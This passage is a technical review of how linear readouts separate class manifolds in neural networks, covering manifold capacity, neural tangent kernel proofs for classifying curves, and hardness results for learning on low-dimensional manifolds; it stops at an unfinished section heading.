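The hidden layers of a trained classifier turn each input into a list of features (the outputs of the neurons in the last hidden layer), and the output layer usually just takes weighted sums of them. Whether this linear readout can separate the classes depends on how the features of each class are arranged. Researchers in statistical physics and neuroscience have worked out how many classes a linear readout can separate, given the shape of the classes. Their measure of capacity is therefore a property of the data as a network represents them, unlike capacity bounds, which apply to a whole family of networks.

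### Two points per feature

The theory starts from single points. Suppose P points have N features each and every point gets one of two labels at random. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the number of labellings, out of 2^P, that a hyperplane through the origin can separate:

S(P, N) = 2 · [C(P − 1, 0) + C(P − 1, 1) + … + C(P − 1, N − 1)].

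The points have to be in general position, which here means that any N of them are linearly independent. Apart from that, the number doesn't depend on where they are.

Orhan (2014) proves this in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* by adding one point at a time. If a hyperplane that produces a given labelling of the old points can also pass through the new point, tilting it slightly puts the new point on either side, so the labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. A hyperplane that has to pass through a given point has one fewer degree of freedom, so S(P, N − 1) labellings extend in two ways. Therefore S(P + 1, N) = S(P, N) + S(P, N − 1), and repeating this step gives the formula.

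For four points in the plane, the formula gives 8 of the 16 labellings. The share is exactly half whenever P = 2N, and for large N it drops very suddenly around that value. With 1,000 features, a hyperplane can separate about 99% of the labellings of 1,900 points, half of those of 2,000 points and 1.5% of those of 2,100. Cover therefore puts the capacity of a linear classifier at two points per feature. (Its VC dimension, which counts every labelling instead of a typical one, is only N.)

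Cover also asked what a successful fit implies about a new point. He called the new point ambiguous if some hyperplanes that fit the training labels put it in one class and some put it in the other. For a labeling drawn at random from the separable ones, the new point is ambiguous with probability S(P, N − 1)/S(P, N). With 1,000 features, this probability is about 96% after 2,000 training points and about 11% after 10,000. Real data points cluster by category, but the calculation leaves out any such clustering, as Cover points out.

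### From points to manifolds

In *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) replace each point with a manifold, the set of all feature vectors that one object produces as its pose, position or lighting changes. They use the word loosely enough to include a finite set of photographs. Each manifold gets one random label, and a hyperplane must put all of the manifold's points on the correct side, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave every image its own random label when they trained networks. The capacity α is the largest ratio P/N of manifolds to features at which a hyperplane can separate randomly labelled manifolds with high probability.

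Two extreme cases limit α. If the manifolds shrink to points, α is 2. If each one grows until it fills a flat k-dimensional space, the hyperplane must run parallel to all k directions of every manifold. This uses up Pk of the N dimensions, and the manifolds behave like points in the remaining N − Pk. Cover's limit then becomes P = 2(N − Pk), so α = P/N = 2/(1 + 2k). For k = 20, the capacity lies between 0.049 and 2.

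Where it lies depends on a small number of points. Among all the hyperplanes that separate the manifolds, consider the one with the widest margin. Its weight vector is a weighted sum of at most one point from each manifold, called the anchor point. The anchor point can also lie between points of the manifold, because a hyperplane that separates two sets separates everything between their points as well. If the other manifolds move or change labels, the anchor point moves too, so each manifold has a whole distribution of anchor points. Chung and colleagues define two quantities from it:

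- The manifold radius R_M is the root-mean-square distance of the anchor points from the manifold's centre, divided by the distance of the centre from the origin.
- The manifold dimension D_M is the average of (t · s)². Here t is a random vector with one standard Gaussian coordinate for each direction the manifold spans, and s is the unit vector from the centre towards the anchor point. The vector t represents the combined influence of all the other manifolds.

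In a k-dimensional ball, the anchor point lies directly opposite t, so (t · s)² is the squared length of t, which is k on average. In an elongated shape, the anchor point stays near the long axes whatever the direction of t, so D_M is smaller. For example, one class of photographs that Chung and colleagues studied spans 1,023 directions in the last layer of GoogLeNet, an image network, but a small ellipsoid with the same proportions as the class has a D_M of only about 15.

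Manifold dimension can also be much larger than intrinsic dimension. A closed curve has d = 1, but if it winds through 20 perpendicular directions, its D_M is roughly 6 when the curve is small and approaches 20 when it is large. Because a hyperplane is flat, every direction in which the curve extends can make the curve harder to separate from other manifolds.

### The capacity formula

For manifolds of high dimension, R_M and D_M are enough to determine the capacity:

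α ≈ α₀(R_M√D_M / √(1 + R_M²)).

The function α₀(κ) is the number of points per feature that a hyperplane can separate with a margin of κ. Elizabeth Gardner calculated it in 1988, and it satisfies

1/α₀(κ) = (1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ),

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With κ = 0 this gives Cover's two points per feature. The formula treats each manifold as a point at its centre that needs a margin, because the manifold extends about R_M√D_M from its centre towards the hyperplane.

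When the margin is large, α₀(κ) is close to 1/κ², and the formula becomes

α ≈ (1 + 1/R_M²)/D_M.

For manifolds of radius 1 and dimension 20, the approximate capacity is 2/20 = 0.1 manifolds per feature, so a linear readout with 1,000 features can separate about 100 manifolds, compared with 2,000 points. The full formula gives 0.091, or 91 manifolds.

The short formula is inaccurate for small manifolds. With radius 0.1 and dimension 20, it gives a capacity of about 5, which is impossible because the capacity for points is only 2. The full formula gives 1.04. Chung and colleagues found that the full formula works well in practice if D_M is about 5 or more. They derived it with the replica method, a statistical physics calculation that is not fully rigorous, assuming that N and P are very large and that the manifolds have random positions and orientations. *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional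 convex learning problems* (2024) later derived the capacity differently.

### Measurements in trained networks

In *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) applied the theory to AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They sampled 4,096 neurons from each layer and recorded their responses to images from 50 classes. In one version of the experiment, they built each manifold from the 10% of a class's images that AlexNet recognized most confidently.

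In AlexNet, the average manifold dimension for these images fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last hidden layer, and the radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. With these values, the full formula gives a capacity of about 0.019 at the start, enough for 4,096 features to separate about 75 manifolds, and about 0.11 at the last hidden layer, enough for about 465. Most of the increase came in the last layers. Capacity was higher in VGG-16 than in AlexNet, and higher still in residual networks such as ResNet-50, in line with their accuracy on ImageNet.

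The centres of real classes tend to lie in similar directions rather than random ones, which makes random labellings harder to separate. Cohen and colleagues removed the shared directions before applying the formula, and found that the correlations between centres also declined from layer to layer.

They also measured capacity directly to check the formula. They projected the features onto n random directions, gave the classes random labels, and found the n at which a hyperplane could separate half of the labellings. The ratio of P to this n agreed well with the theory, even though photographs violate its assumptions.

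In networks with the same architecture but random weights, capacity and geometry hardly improved across the layers, and the correlations between centres did not fall, so training must have produced the better arrangement. This means capacity has to be measured after training and can't be used to predict which network will arrange its classes well.

### What the dimension of 80 means

For M random points, the theory predicts a manifold dimension of about 0.73M, a radius of 1.46 and a capacity of 2/M. With 100 points, the dimension is 73 and the capacity is 0.02, close to the values for AlexNet's input pixels. A linear readout can therefore separate classes of images by their pixels hardly better than it can separate images grouped at random.

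The dimension of a random cloud also grows with the number of points, so the value of 80 depends on the number of images sampled and is not an estimate of the intrinsic dimension of a class. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each capacity with the capacity for randomly grouped images. The two are about equal for pixels, but in the last layers the capacity for the true classes is about ten times higher.

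They also made manifolds with a known number of degrees of freedom by shifting or shearing a single image. For the largest distortions, the capacity in the last layer was almost 100 times that of the pixels. For shifted images, much of the drop in dimension came in the first convolutional layer.

### Which changes raise the capacity

To test whether radius and dimension account for the capacity, Cohen and colleagues replaced each manifold with a ball of the same radius and dimension. The capacity stayed nearly the same. They then let only the dimension change from layer to layer and kept the radius at its value for the pixels. The balls still had 90% of the full capacity in the early layers and 55% in the last ones. When only the radius changed, capacity improved little, so the fall in dimension explains more of the improvement.

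No single operation in the network explains the improvement. ReLU usually reduces the radius and the correlations between centres but raises the dimension. Pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, reduces radius and dimension but usually raises the correlations. In trained networks, the early sequences of convolution, ReLU and pooling lower the correlations and tend to lower the radius and dimension too.

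Naitzat and colleagues found that Betti numbers also fall from layer to layer, but they don't determine whether a hyperplane can separate two classes. Radius and dimension are more useful because the formula connects them directly to separability.

### Random labellings and the ones a classifier needs

Fifty classes can be divided into two groups in about 10^15 ways, and capacity measures how many classes there can be before a linear readout fails on a typical division. A classifier needs only the 50 divisions that set one class against all the others, and these can be much easier to separate. For example, suppose each class is a different point on a circle, with a constant third feature in place of a bias. A straight line can cut off any point from the rest, so a linear readout can recognize every class. But by Cover's formula it can separate only 2,452 of the 10^15 divisions, and its capacity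 is about six classes.

Clustering similar classes also lowers the capacity. If all the animals lie close together and all the vehicles lie somewhere else, a linear readout can easily separate animals from vehicles but has more difficulty separating two random groups of classes. Cohen and colleagues accept that clustering may still help with particular tasks.

Chung and colleagues extended the theory to labellings that split the classes unequally. If only a small fraction f of the labels is positive, the capacity for points grows like 1/(f|log f|). The capacity for manifolds also grows, but only if f times the squared radius is much less than 1. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025), which applies manifold capacity to language models, uses only labellings that set one class against the rest.

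*Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026), another extension, replaces the class labels with continuous values and studies how many manifolds per feature a linear readout can fit within a given error. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also extends the analysis, measuring how capacity changes as a language model works through a problem.

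High capacity also doesn't guarantee good performance on new images. The theory covers whether a hyperplane can separate manifolds that are already known, but not whether a hyperplane fitted to a sample will classify the rest of each manifold correctly. Cohen and colleagues left this question open but expected better generalization when the manifolds have smaller radii and dimensions.

### Capacity and the features a network learns

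Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, prove a link between capacity and accuracy in a simple case. Their network has one hidden layer and fixed random output weights, and the labels depend on one hidden direction in the data. The hidden weights take a single gradient step. If the numbers of inputs, neurons and training examples all grow in proportion, a larger step always increases capacity, and prediction accuracy increases with capacity. The proof doesn't extend to later steps, so it doesn't cover ordinary training.

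One set of experiments used capacity to measure how much a network's features change. A network can become more accurate while its hidden weights barely move ("lazy" training) or by learning new features ("rich" training). The experiments trained VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and varied a scale factor that shifts training from one kind to the other. Test accuracy rose in both kinds of training, but capacity rose more the richer the training was.

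Two networks can have the same capacity but different manifold geometry, since a larger radius can offset a smaller dimension. Chou and colleagues found this in recurrent networks trained on simple decision tasks. The networks all reached about the same capacity, but those whose starting weight matrix had low rank (few independent rows) ended with manifolds of larger radius and smaller dimension.

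As training became very rich, accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept improving, but when the researchers trained a new linear readout on the same features to recognize the classes of CIFAR-100, its accuracy dropped sharply. Features that suit the training classes can evidently be poor for other classes.

### Predicting performance on new classes

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, tried to predict such failures from the training classes alone. They use a newer version of the formula,

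α = Ψ(1 + 1/R²)/D,

with effective versions of the radius and dimension. The extra factor Ψ, called utility, lies between 0 and 1. It is low when a network has compressed its classes in ways that do little to separate them.

They trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 with different settings, all to more than 99% training accuracy and 88–95% test accuracy. The networks with lower dimension and utility generally did worse when a new linear readout had to recognize classes from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. So although a low dimension raises the capacity for the training classes, here it went with worse performance on new ones. This is compatible with what Cohen and colleagues expected, which concerned new images of the same classes. For corrupted images of the CIFAR-10 classes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of performance. Untrained networks also have a high dimension but poor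 features, so the pattern only applies to trained networks of similar accuracy.

Chou and colleagues then compared older and newer sets of weights for the same public networks. The newer set was always more accurate on ImageNet. Their published table covers 14 such pairs on nine other image collections, for 126 comparisons. The set with higher dimension and utility did better in 92 of them, or 73%. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have been right in only 40.

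A much simpler rule does almost as well as the geometric measures, which weakens the evidence for them. Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, and the measures favoured the older weights in 13 of the 14 pairs. The two sets of weights come from different training recipes, which may have affected both the geometry and the performance on new classes. The result also varied between architectures, and the measures were right in only 12 of 27 comparisons for the three vision transformers in the table.

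## Training a network to separate two curves

The size bounds for manifolds guarantee that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. *Deep Networks and the Multiple Manifold Problem* (Buchanan, Gilboa and Wright, 2020) poses a problem that includes training. The two classes are disjoint smooth curves on the unit sphere in D-dimensional space. A fully connected ReLU network starts from random weights and is trained by gradient descent on points sampled from the curves, with labels 1 and −1. Training succeeds if the output has the right sign at every point of both curves, which means the network classifies all new inputs from the curves correctly, whatever their distribution.

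Curves like these arise when one property of an image varies. For example, rotating a picture of a digit through a full circle traces a closed curve in pixel space. If every image is scaled to length 1, the curve lies on the unit sphere. A real class contains many different pictures, so a single curve is a very simple model of it.

### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose the network outputs f(x′) at a training point x′ with label y. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error at x′ changes the weights by −η(f(x′) − y)∇f(x′). Here η is the step size, and the gradient ∇f(x′) lists how strongly the output at x′ responds to each weight. If the step is small, the output at any other input x changes by about

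−η · (f(x′) − y) · Θ(x, x′), where Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

The function Θ is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. It measures how much a correction at x′ also changes the output at x. For a network with one hidden layer of n random ReLU neurons, in which only the hidden weights are trained, the kernel is close to

(n/2) · (1 − ν/π) · cos ν,

where ν is the angle between x and x′. The factor 1 − ν/π is the share of the neurons switched on by x that x′ also switches on.

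Normally the kernel changes during training because the gradients depend on the weights. But in a very wide network, tiny changes to many weights can add up to a large change in the output, so the kernel stays almost fixed. Each step then changes the error ζ(x), the output minus the label, linearly, by subtracting η times the average of Θ(x, x′)ζ(x′) over the training points x′.

The kernel's eigenfunctions are error patterns that the kernel only multiplies by a number λ (the eigenvalue). Under this rule, each training step multiplies such a pattern by 1 − ηλ. After 100 steps, less than 0.003% of the pattern is left if ηλ is 0.1, but 99% is left if ηλ is 0.0001.

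According to *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025), the final output of such a network has an explicit formula provided that the matrix of kernel values between training points is invertible. The network then fits any training labels, even random ones. It is harder to determine whether the network is also correct between the training points.

### Certificates

The error falls quickly if it consists mainly of patterns with large eigenvalues. For general curves, nobody can write down the eigenfunctions to check this directly, so Buchanan and colleagues look for a certificate, a small function g on the curves that the kernel maps to approximately the initial error. If the initial error contains an amount c of a pattern with eigenvalue λ, then g must contain c/λ of it. A small g is therefore possible only if patterns with small eigenvalues make up very little of the initial error. For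 a network with L layers of width n, the difference between the kernel's output and the initial error must be at most 1/L and the size of g at most 1/n, up to logarithms and constants that depend on the data density.

The output of a deep and very wide random network is nearly constant over both curves, so the initial error is close to one constant on the first curve and another on the second. Certificates therefore depend on the labels as well as the inputs. If short stretches of each curve had alternating labels, the initial error would oscillate rapidly along the curve. Rapid oscillations have small eigenvalues, so the certificate would need to be much larger.

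Buchanan and colleagues prove that gradient descent separates the curves with high probability if a certificate exists and the network and sample are large enough. They could construct a certificate only for circles around a common axis, like two circles of latitude on a globe. A depth of order 1/Δ is enough for this certificate, where Δ is the angle between the circles. This is an easy case because a plane between the circles separates them.

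### How depth keeps the curves from interfering

Wang, Buchanan and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Networks Provably Classify Data on Curves*, construct certificates for almost any pair of smooth closed curves. The curves must not cross themselves or each other, and no two points may be more than 90 degrees apart on the sphere. (Images with non-negative pixel values meet the second condition.)

The difficulty is that a correction on one curve also changes the output on the other. Depth reduces this interference. For a wide network with L hidden layers, the kernel is approximately

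(n/2) · Σ (1 − ν_ℓ/π)(1 − ν_(ℓ+1)/π) ⋯ (1 − ν_(L−1)/π),

where the sum runs over ℓ = 0, …, L − 1 and ν_ℓ is the angle between the two inputs after ℓ layers. Each random layer reduces this angle. An angle of 90 degrees becomes about 71, then 60, then 53. If the inputs are identical, every factor is 1 and the sum is L. If they differ, most terms are products of many factors below 1, so the sum is much smaller.

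The proof subtracts the kernel's smallest value because it acts as a constant that shifts all outputs together. By the formula, the remainder falls to half its peak at an angle of 90 degrees with one hidden layer, but at less than 5 degrees with 50.

In a deep network, most of the remaining kernel's weight therefore lies on a short stretch of curve around each point. Such a stretch is almost straight, so the kernel there depends only on the distance along the curve. Its eigenfunctions are sine and cosine waves, and the slow waves have large eigenvalues. Wang and colleagues first solve for g with this simplified kernel. They then correct g for the omitted part of the kernel, correct it again for the error this causes, and so on. The corrections converge if the omitted part is smaller than the eigenvalues of the slow waves. Finally, they use the smoothness of the curves to show that the solution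 also works for fast waves.

The omitted part also makes the required depth so large. Beyond its peak, the kernel falls only as 1/ν, so its total weight near a point grows like log L. Distant parts of the curves can contribute as much as a constant times length times curvature, however deep the network is. For log L to exceed this amount, L has to be exponential in length times curvature.

### The theorem in numbers

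The theorem of Wang and colleagues uses four properties of the curves:

- The total length of the two curves.
- The maximum curvature κ, which measures how sharply a curve turns away from a great circle.
- The separation Δ, the smallest angle between points that lie on different curves or far apart along the same curve.
- The "clover number", which counts how many separate stretches of curve come back close to a single point.

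The reach combines curvature and separation into one number. The clover number adds a measure of how often a curve nearly returns to itself. For example, a handwritten 1 looks almost the same after half a turn, so the curve of its rotations nearly meets itself, whereas a 4 has no such symmetry. Wang and colleagues also drew four clover-shaped curves with the same length and maximum curvature but different clover numbers. The computed certificate was larger when the clover number was higher.

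With probability at least 1 − δ, gradient descent on the squared error classifies every point of both curves correctly under these conditions, up to constants:

- **Depth:** L is at least exp(C · length · κ) and at least (Δ√(1 + κ²))^(−C′ · clover number). It also has to exceed a polynomial in the length, 1/Δ and the higher derivatives of the curves, and a term for the density of the data.
- **Width:** L^99 · log⁹(1/δ) · log¹⁸(LD).
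- **Training examples:** L^10.
- **Training steps:** at most about L², with a suitable step size.

The ambient dimension D appears only in logarithms. According to Wang and colleagues, this was the first such guarantee for deep networks on curved data to depend only on intrinsic properties of the data. It covers representation, training and performance on new inputs.

However, for L = 10, the theorem requires 10^10 training examples and a network width of 10^99 before logarithmic factors. With D = 3,072 and δ = 0.05, these factors multiply the width by more than 10^22.

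Ten layers are probably too few for the theorem to apply to any curves. In the most favourable case (D = 3, balanced classes, uniform density and a total length of 1), the density term is above 10^32, even if the guarantee only has to hold with a probability of 63%. An unspecified constant multiplies this term, so the theorem allows L = 10 only if that constant is extremely small.

The exponential term also grows quickly. If the unspecified constant C is 1, the required depth is about 22,000 when the product of length and curvature is 10, and about 485 million when it is 20. Shrinking the curves does not help much, because their curvature increases as their length falls. For any very small circle, the product is close to 2π.

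The 99th power in the width requirement probably reflects the method of proof. At the start of training, a width proportional to the depth, up to logarithmic factors, is enough to keep the kernel close to its formula. Buchanan and colleagues explain that the full requirement is much larger because their proof treats every change in the kernel during training as harmful.

### Sufficient, but not necessary

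Yao and colleagues misread the work of Buchanan and colleagues when they cite it as "a lower bound on the size of classifiers". The theorems show that networks of the stated size succeed, but leave open whether smaller ones would too. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) correctly describes the result as a proof that sufficiently wide and deep networks can learn to separate the curves.

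Much smaller networks can represent the same classifiers. The construction with one neuron per ball is even simpler on a sphere, where max(0, c·x − b) is positive only on a cap around the point c. If class 1 has length 10 and the classes are at least 0.1 radians apart, one hidden layer of 100 neurons is enough. Lee and colleagues study the same problem as Buchanan and colleagues, but ask only which architectures can separate the classes. Their result that 24 hidden neurons can separate two interleaved spirals doesn't guarantee that training will succeed.

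The theorem can also require great depth for classes that are easy to separate. If a plane separates a long, winding curve from the other class, one neuron is enough, but the depth in the theorem is still exponential in length times curvature. Two stretches of the same curve that nearly touch also make Δ small, even though they have the same label.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and explain that loose estimates are only part of it. For such curves, a small certificate generally exists only if the network is deep. Part of the reason is that the squared error requires outputs of exactly 1 and −1, while a classifier only needs the right signs. Other proof methods can show that networks learn easy classifications efficiently.

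Wang and colleagues leave open whether a deep kernel can efficiently separate some curves that a shallow one cannot. For data spread evenly over a sphere, extra layers make little difference in the fixed-kernel regime. With infinitely many layers, the kernel becomes a spike, so corrections at the training points no longer carry over to other points and the network cannot generalize.

They did find an effect of depth in networks of ordinary size. They placed two curves in 128-dimensional space, 0.2 to 1.0 radians apart, and drew 400 training points from each. The networks were 256 units wide and had 2 to 10 layers. After 100,000 steps, the training error was low only if the kernel's peak was narrow compared with the distance between the curves, so closer curves needed deeper networks. This suggests that the mechanism in the proof also works far outside the theorem's conditions. But they measured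 only training error after a fixed number of steps, so the shallower networks might have succeeded with more training.

The theorem requires curves with five continuous derivatives, which limits its connection to images. Buchanan and colleagues note that moving or rotating objects in images generally produces manifolds that are not even differentiable, so a bound on curvature may be unrealistic.

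### Beyond fixed kernels and curves

Training with a nearly fixed kernel is called "lazy" training because the network learns no new features. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) points to growing evidence that practical networks often do not train this way. So although the two-curve theorem proves that gradient descent can work on curved data, it may not describe how gradient descent works in ordinary networks.

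In *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) extend the fixed-kernel regime to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. With ordinary labels, this loss approaches zero only as the outputs grow without limit, and the growing weights eventually change the kernel. Plenk and colleagues prove that the kernel stays nearly fixed in wide networks if training penalizes the distance of the weights from their starting values. Softening the labels also works, because the difference between the best outputs is then finite. If the targets for two classes are 90% and 10%, for instance, the difference is log 9, or about 2.2. Their theorem covers training on a given set of examples, but does not guarantee that the network separates whole manifolds.

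For classes of higher dimension, Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2025), in *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks*, prove a result for flat data. Each class fills an r-dimensional subspace through the origin, and the two subspaces meet only there. A single layer of random neurons that square their weighted sums makes the classes linearly separable, except at the origin, if its width is at least of order

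r³ · log(r/δ) / sin²(θ),

where θ is the smallest angle between the subspaces. The ambient dimension does not appear at all.

This works because a weighted sum of the squares can approximate the squared length of an input's projection onto the first subspace minus that of its projection onto the second. For inputs of length 1, this difference is at least sin²(θ) on the first subspace and at most −sin²(θ) on the second.

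The theorem does not cover training the hidden weights, although in experiments, features that were separable at the start stayed separable. Xu and colleagues suggest that a width of about 1,000 is enough for CIFAR-10, based on subspaces with about ten dimensions. But in their measurements, capturing 99% of a class typically takes 60 to 120 dimensions. With r in that range, r³ is between 216,000 and 1.7 million.

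*On the Intrinsic Dimensions of Data in Kernel Learning* (Takhanov, 2026) covers curved sets of any dimension, and even fractals, but for regression with a fixed kernel, not network training. Its bound on the excess error after N examples falls almost as fast as N^(−(2+k)/(2+2k)), where k is an effective dimension that depends on the kernel and the data. For the ReLU tangent kernel on a smooth d-dimensional manifold, k is at most 2d, so the exponent is at least about 0.67 in size for a curve (d = 1) and 0.51 for d = 26. The excess error is the gap between the learned predictor's error and that of the best predictor of limited size that the kernel allows, which may itself be a poor classifier.

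Results for flat data may not carry over to curved data. *Asymptotic Learning Curves for Diffusion Models with Random Features Score* (George and Macris, 2026) studies models that generate data by removing noise, using networks with random features. On flat manifolds, the number of examples required is proportional to the intrinsic dimension. On curved manifolds, the benefit of a low intrinsic dimension starts to diminish. Wang and colleagues expect their argument to extend to smooth manifolds of higher dimension, but they expect the required network size to grow at least exponentially with that dimension.

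Theories that allow features to change have mostly covered other problems. *Block Coordinate Descent for Neural Networks Provably Finds Global Minima* (2025) describes one such theory, mean-field theory, which follows the distribution of a network's weights during training. Most mean-field results are for networks with two or three layers, while the two-curve theorem relies on a very deep network.

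*Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* considers targets that depend on a single hidden direction in the input. Training a two-layer network to find that direction takes about D^(s/2+2) examples, compared with D^p for a fixed kernel, where D is the input dimension, p is the degree of the target polynomial and s is the order of the lowest term in its expansion. For D = 100, s = 2 and p = 6, the network needs about a million examples and the kernel about a trillion. The result does not apply to classes that lie on curves, because it assumes a low-dimensional target function but lets the inputs fill the whole space.

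## Low-dimensional data on which learning is still hard

The theorem of Wang and colleagues guarantees that training can separate two curves, but the networks it requires grow exponentially with length times curvature. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, Kiani, Wang and Weber prove that a low dimension and a limit on curvature are not enough to make efficient learning possible, even when a small network represents the target exactly. The manifold's volume (its length, for a curve) matters too.

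### Efficient learning and statistical queries

In this setting, the learner receives random points x from a manifold, together with the outputs f(x) of an unknown network f from a known class. The class is efficiently learnable if a single algorithm, for every f in the class and any ε and δ, finds a function with root-mean-square error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples and the computing time may grow only polynomially in D, 1/ε and 1/δ. The function it finds doesn't have to be a network, and the algorithm's designer may know the manifold exactly.

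Proving that no efficient algorithm exists is difficult, so the main theorem covers only statistical query algorithms, a restricted class that Michael Kearns introduced. Such an algorithm submits a function g(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and a tolerance t, and receives some number within t of the average of g over the data. It has no access to individual examples. Gradient descent roughly fits this description, because the gradient of the average loss is also an average over the data. One step for a network with W weights takes W queries.

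*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a query with tolerance t can be answered by averaging over about 1/t² examples, up to a logarithmic factor. A tolerance of 0.001 therefore takes on the order of a million examples, and a tolerance of 2^(−D) takes exponentially many in D.

### Why parities defeat averages

The standard hard problem for such algorithms is parity. The inputs are strings of k random bits, and the label is 1 if the number of ones in a hidden subset S of the positions is odd. There are 2^k possible subsets.

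If two inputs are different and neither is all zeros, their labels under a random S are independent coin flips, so the correct answer to any fixed query varies little with S. Its variance is at most 2η, where η is the probability that two random inputs coincide or that one of them is all zeros, which is less than 3 · 2^(−k). By Chebyshev's inequality, the answer differs from its mean by more than t for at most a share 2η/t² of the subsets. The mean is a permitted answer for all the other subsets, so answering with the mean rules out at most that share per query. The algorithm therefore needs at least t²/(2η) queries, which is more than 10^23 for 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001.

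### A curve through exponentially many corners

Random bits are the corners of a k-dimensional cube, which is not a low-dimensional manifold. Kiani and colleagues thread a single closed curve past all of them:

1. **Put the corners in order.** A Gray code lists all strings of k bits so that each differs from the next in one bit. For three bits, one such list is 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100, and the last string also differs from the first in one bit.
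2. **Round off the path.** The curve follows the edges of the cube in this order, but replaces every turn with a quarter circle that runs from the middle of one edge to the middle of the next. These arcs have radius 1/2, and the whole curve has reach 1/2. Its length is 2^k · π/4, or about 10^30 for 100 bits.
3. **Raise the reach.** If every bit appears 4τ² times among the coordinates, each step of the code changes 4τ² coordinates at once. The arcs then have radius τ, and so does the reach. The price is that D coordinates have room for only about D/(4τ²) different bits.
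4. **Recover random bits.** The Gray code changes its last bits most often and its first bits rarely. With 100 bits, the first 50 are exactly 0 or 1 everywhere except on a share of about 2 · 10^(−15) of the curve. All 2^50 combinations are equally common, so a random point on the curve supplies 50 random bits.
5. **Write the label as a network.** Add up the coordinates in S and apply a zigzag that is 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd numbers. This is the zigzag that Montúfar and colleagues use for folding, and it takes one ReLU neuron per bit in S.

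The theorem assumes that the reach grows at most like D^α for some α below 1/2. Any statistical query algorithm that learns, up to a small error, all ReLU networks with one hidden layer of width proportional to D on these curves then needs at least on the order of t² · 2^(D^c) queries, where c is a positive constant that depends on α. Multiplying the curve by a flat cube of dimension d − 1 extends the result to any fixed intrinsic dimension d.

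For D = 3,072 and a tolerance of 0.001, the argument gives these limits:

| Reach | Different bits | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,072 | more than 10^455 |
| 2 | 192 | more than 10^21 |
| 5 | 30 | no useful limit |

A small network can represent these targets. If S contains all of the first 50 bits in the 100-bit example, class 1 consists of 2^49 (about 560 trillion) separate stretches of curve, and a single hidden layer of 50 neurons classifies them correctly. A size bound that grows with the number of pieces, such as that of Yao and colleagues, would be enormous here. Only finding the right 50 neurons is hard. So an algorithm that learns from averages can fail even when the data has intrinsic dimension 1 and mild curvature, and a small network fits it perfectly.

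### Learning from single examples

An algorithm that sees individual examples can learn these parities quickly. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) describe the standard method in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*: each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 for the unknown subset S, and Gaussian elimination solves the system. With 50 random bits, 60 examples are enough about 99.9% of the time. The method also works on the winding curve, because the learner can read the bits off the coordinates. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the class can't be learned efficiently.

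A second theorem by Kiani and colleagues covers every polynomial-time algorithm but depends on an assumption from cryptography. The assumption concerns a generator, proposed by Oded Goldreich, that applies one fixed rule to many small selections of bits from a short random string. If no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably distinguish the generator's output from random bits, then none can learn networks with one hidden layer on the winding curve. This holds even if the hidden layer's width grows only like D^0.1, or any other positive power of D. The target functions here are not the parities, which Gaussian elimination can learn in polynomial time.

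### When samples cover the manifold

Learning is easy if the examples leave no large gaps. Kiani and colleagues call a sequence of manifolds efficiently sampleable if, for a fixed intrinsic dimension d, almost every new point lies within a small distance r of one of polynomially many random samples. The learner can then copy the label of the nearest sample. If the target's output changes at most K times as fast as its input, the error is at most Kr at every point within r of a sample. For target networks with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width and polynomially bounded weights, both K and the number of samples are polynomial in D.

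The number of samples needed to cover a d-dimensional manifold at scale r is roughly its volume divided by r^d. For example, a curve of length 10 has 1,000 stretches of length 0.01, and it takes about 7,500 random samples, on average, to hit them all. The winding curve with 100 bits has about 10^32 such stretches. Labels from one part of this curve help little in predicting labels elsewhere, because the label flips whenever a bit in S changes.

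The learner in this guarantee is a lookup table, so the proof doesn't show that gradient descent succeeds. The sample bound is polynomial only because d is fixed. With volume 1, K = 10, an error of 0.1 and d = 26, it is about 10^52 samples.

Several geometric conditions are enough to keep the volume small. One is a positive lower bound on the Ricci curvature, which compares the volume of small regions with that of flat ones. This bound forces the manifold to close up, as a sphere does. The condition has to exclude curves, because their Ricci curvature and the required bound are both zero, and the winding curve would otherwise satisfy it. The curvature can also be negative if the manifold's radius grows no faster than log D.

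Other guarantees also limit the manifold's volume, sometimes indirectly. *Adversarial Manifold Estimation* (Aamari and Knop, 2020) shows how to reconstruct an unknown manifold from statistical queries alone. The number of queries grows almost linearly with D and in proportion to 1/f, where f is the lowest density of the data on the manifold. Since the total probability is 1, the volume can be at most 1/f. On the winding curve with 100 bits, f is about 10^(−30), so the guarantee requires too many queries to be useful. Wu and Maggioni compare upper and lower error bounds for a class of manifolds with explicit limits on both volume and reach. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) also assumes "controlled reach and volume" in its account of error bounds on manifolds.

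### The threshold in the reach

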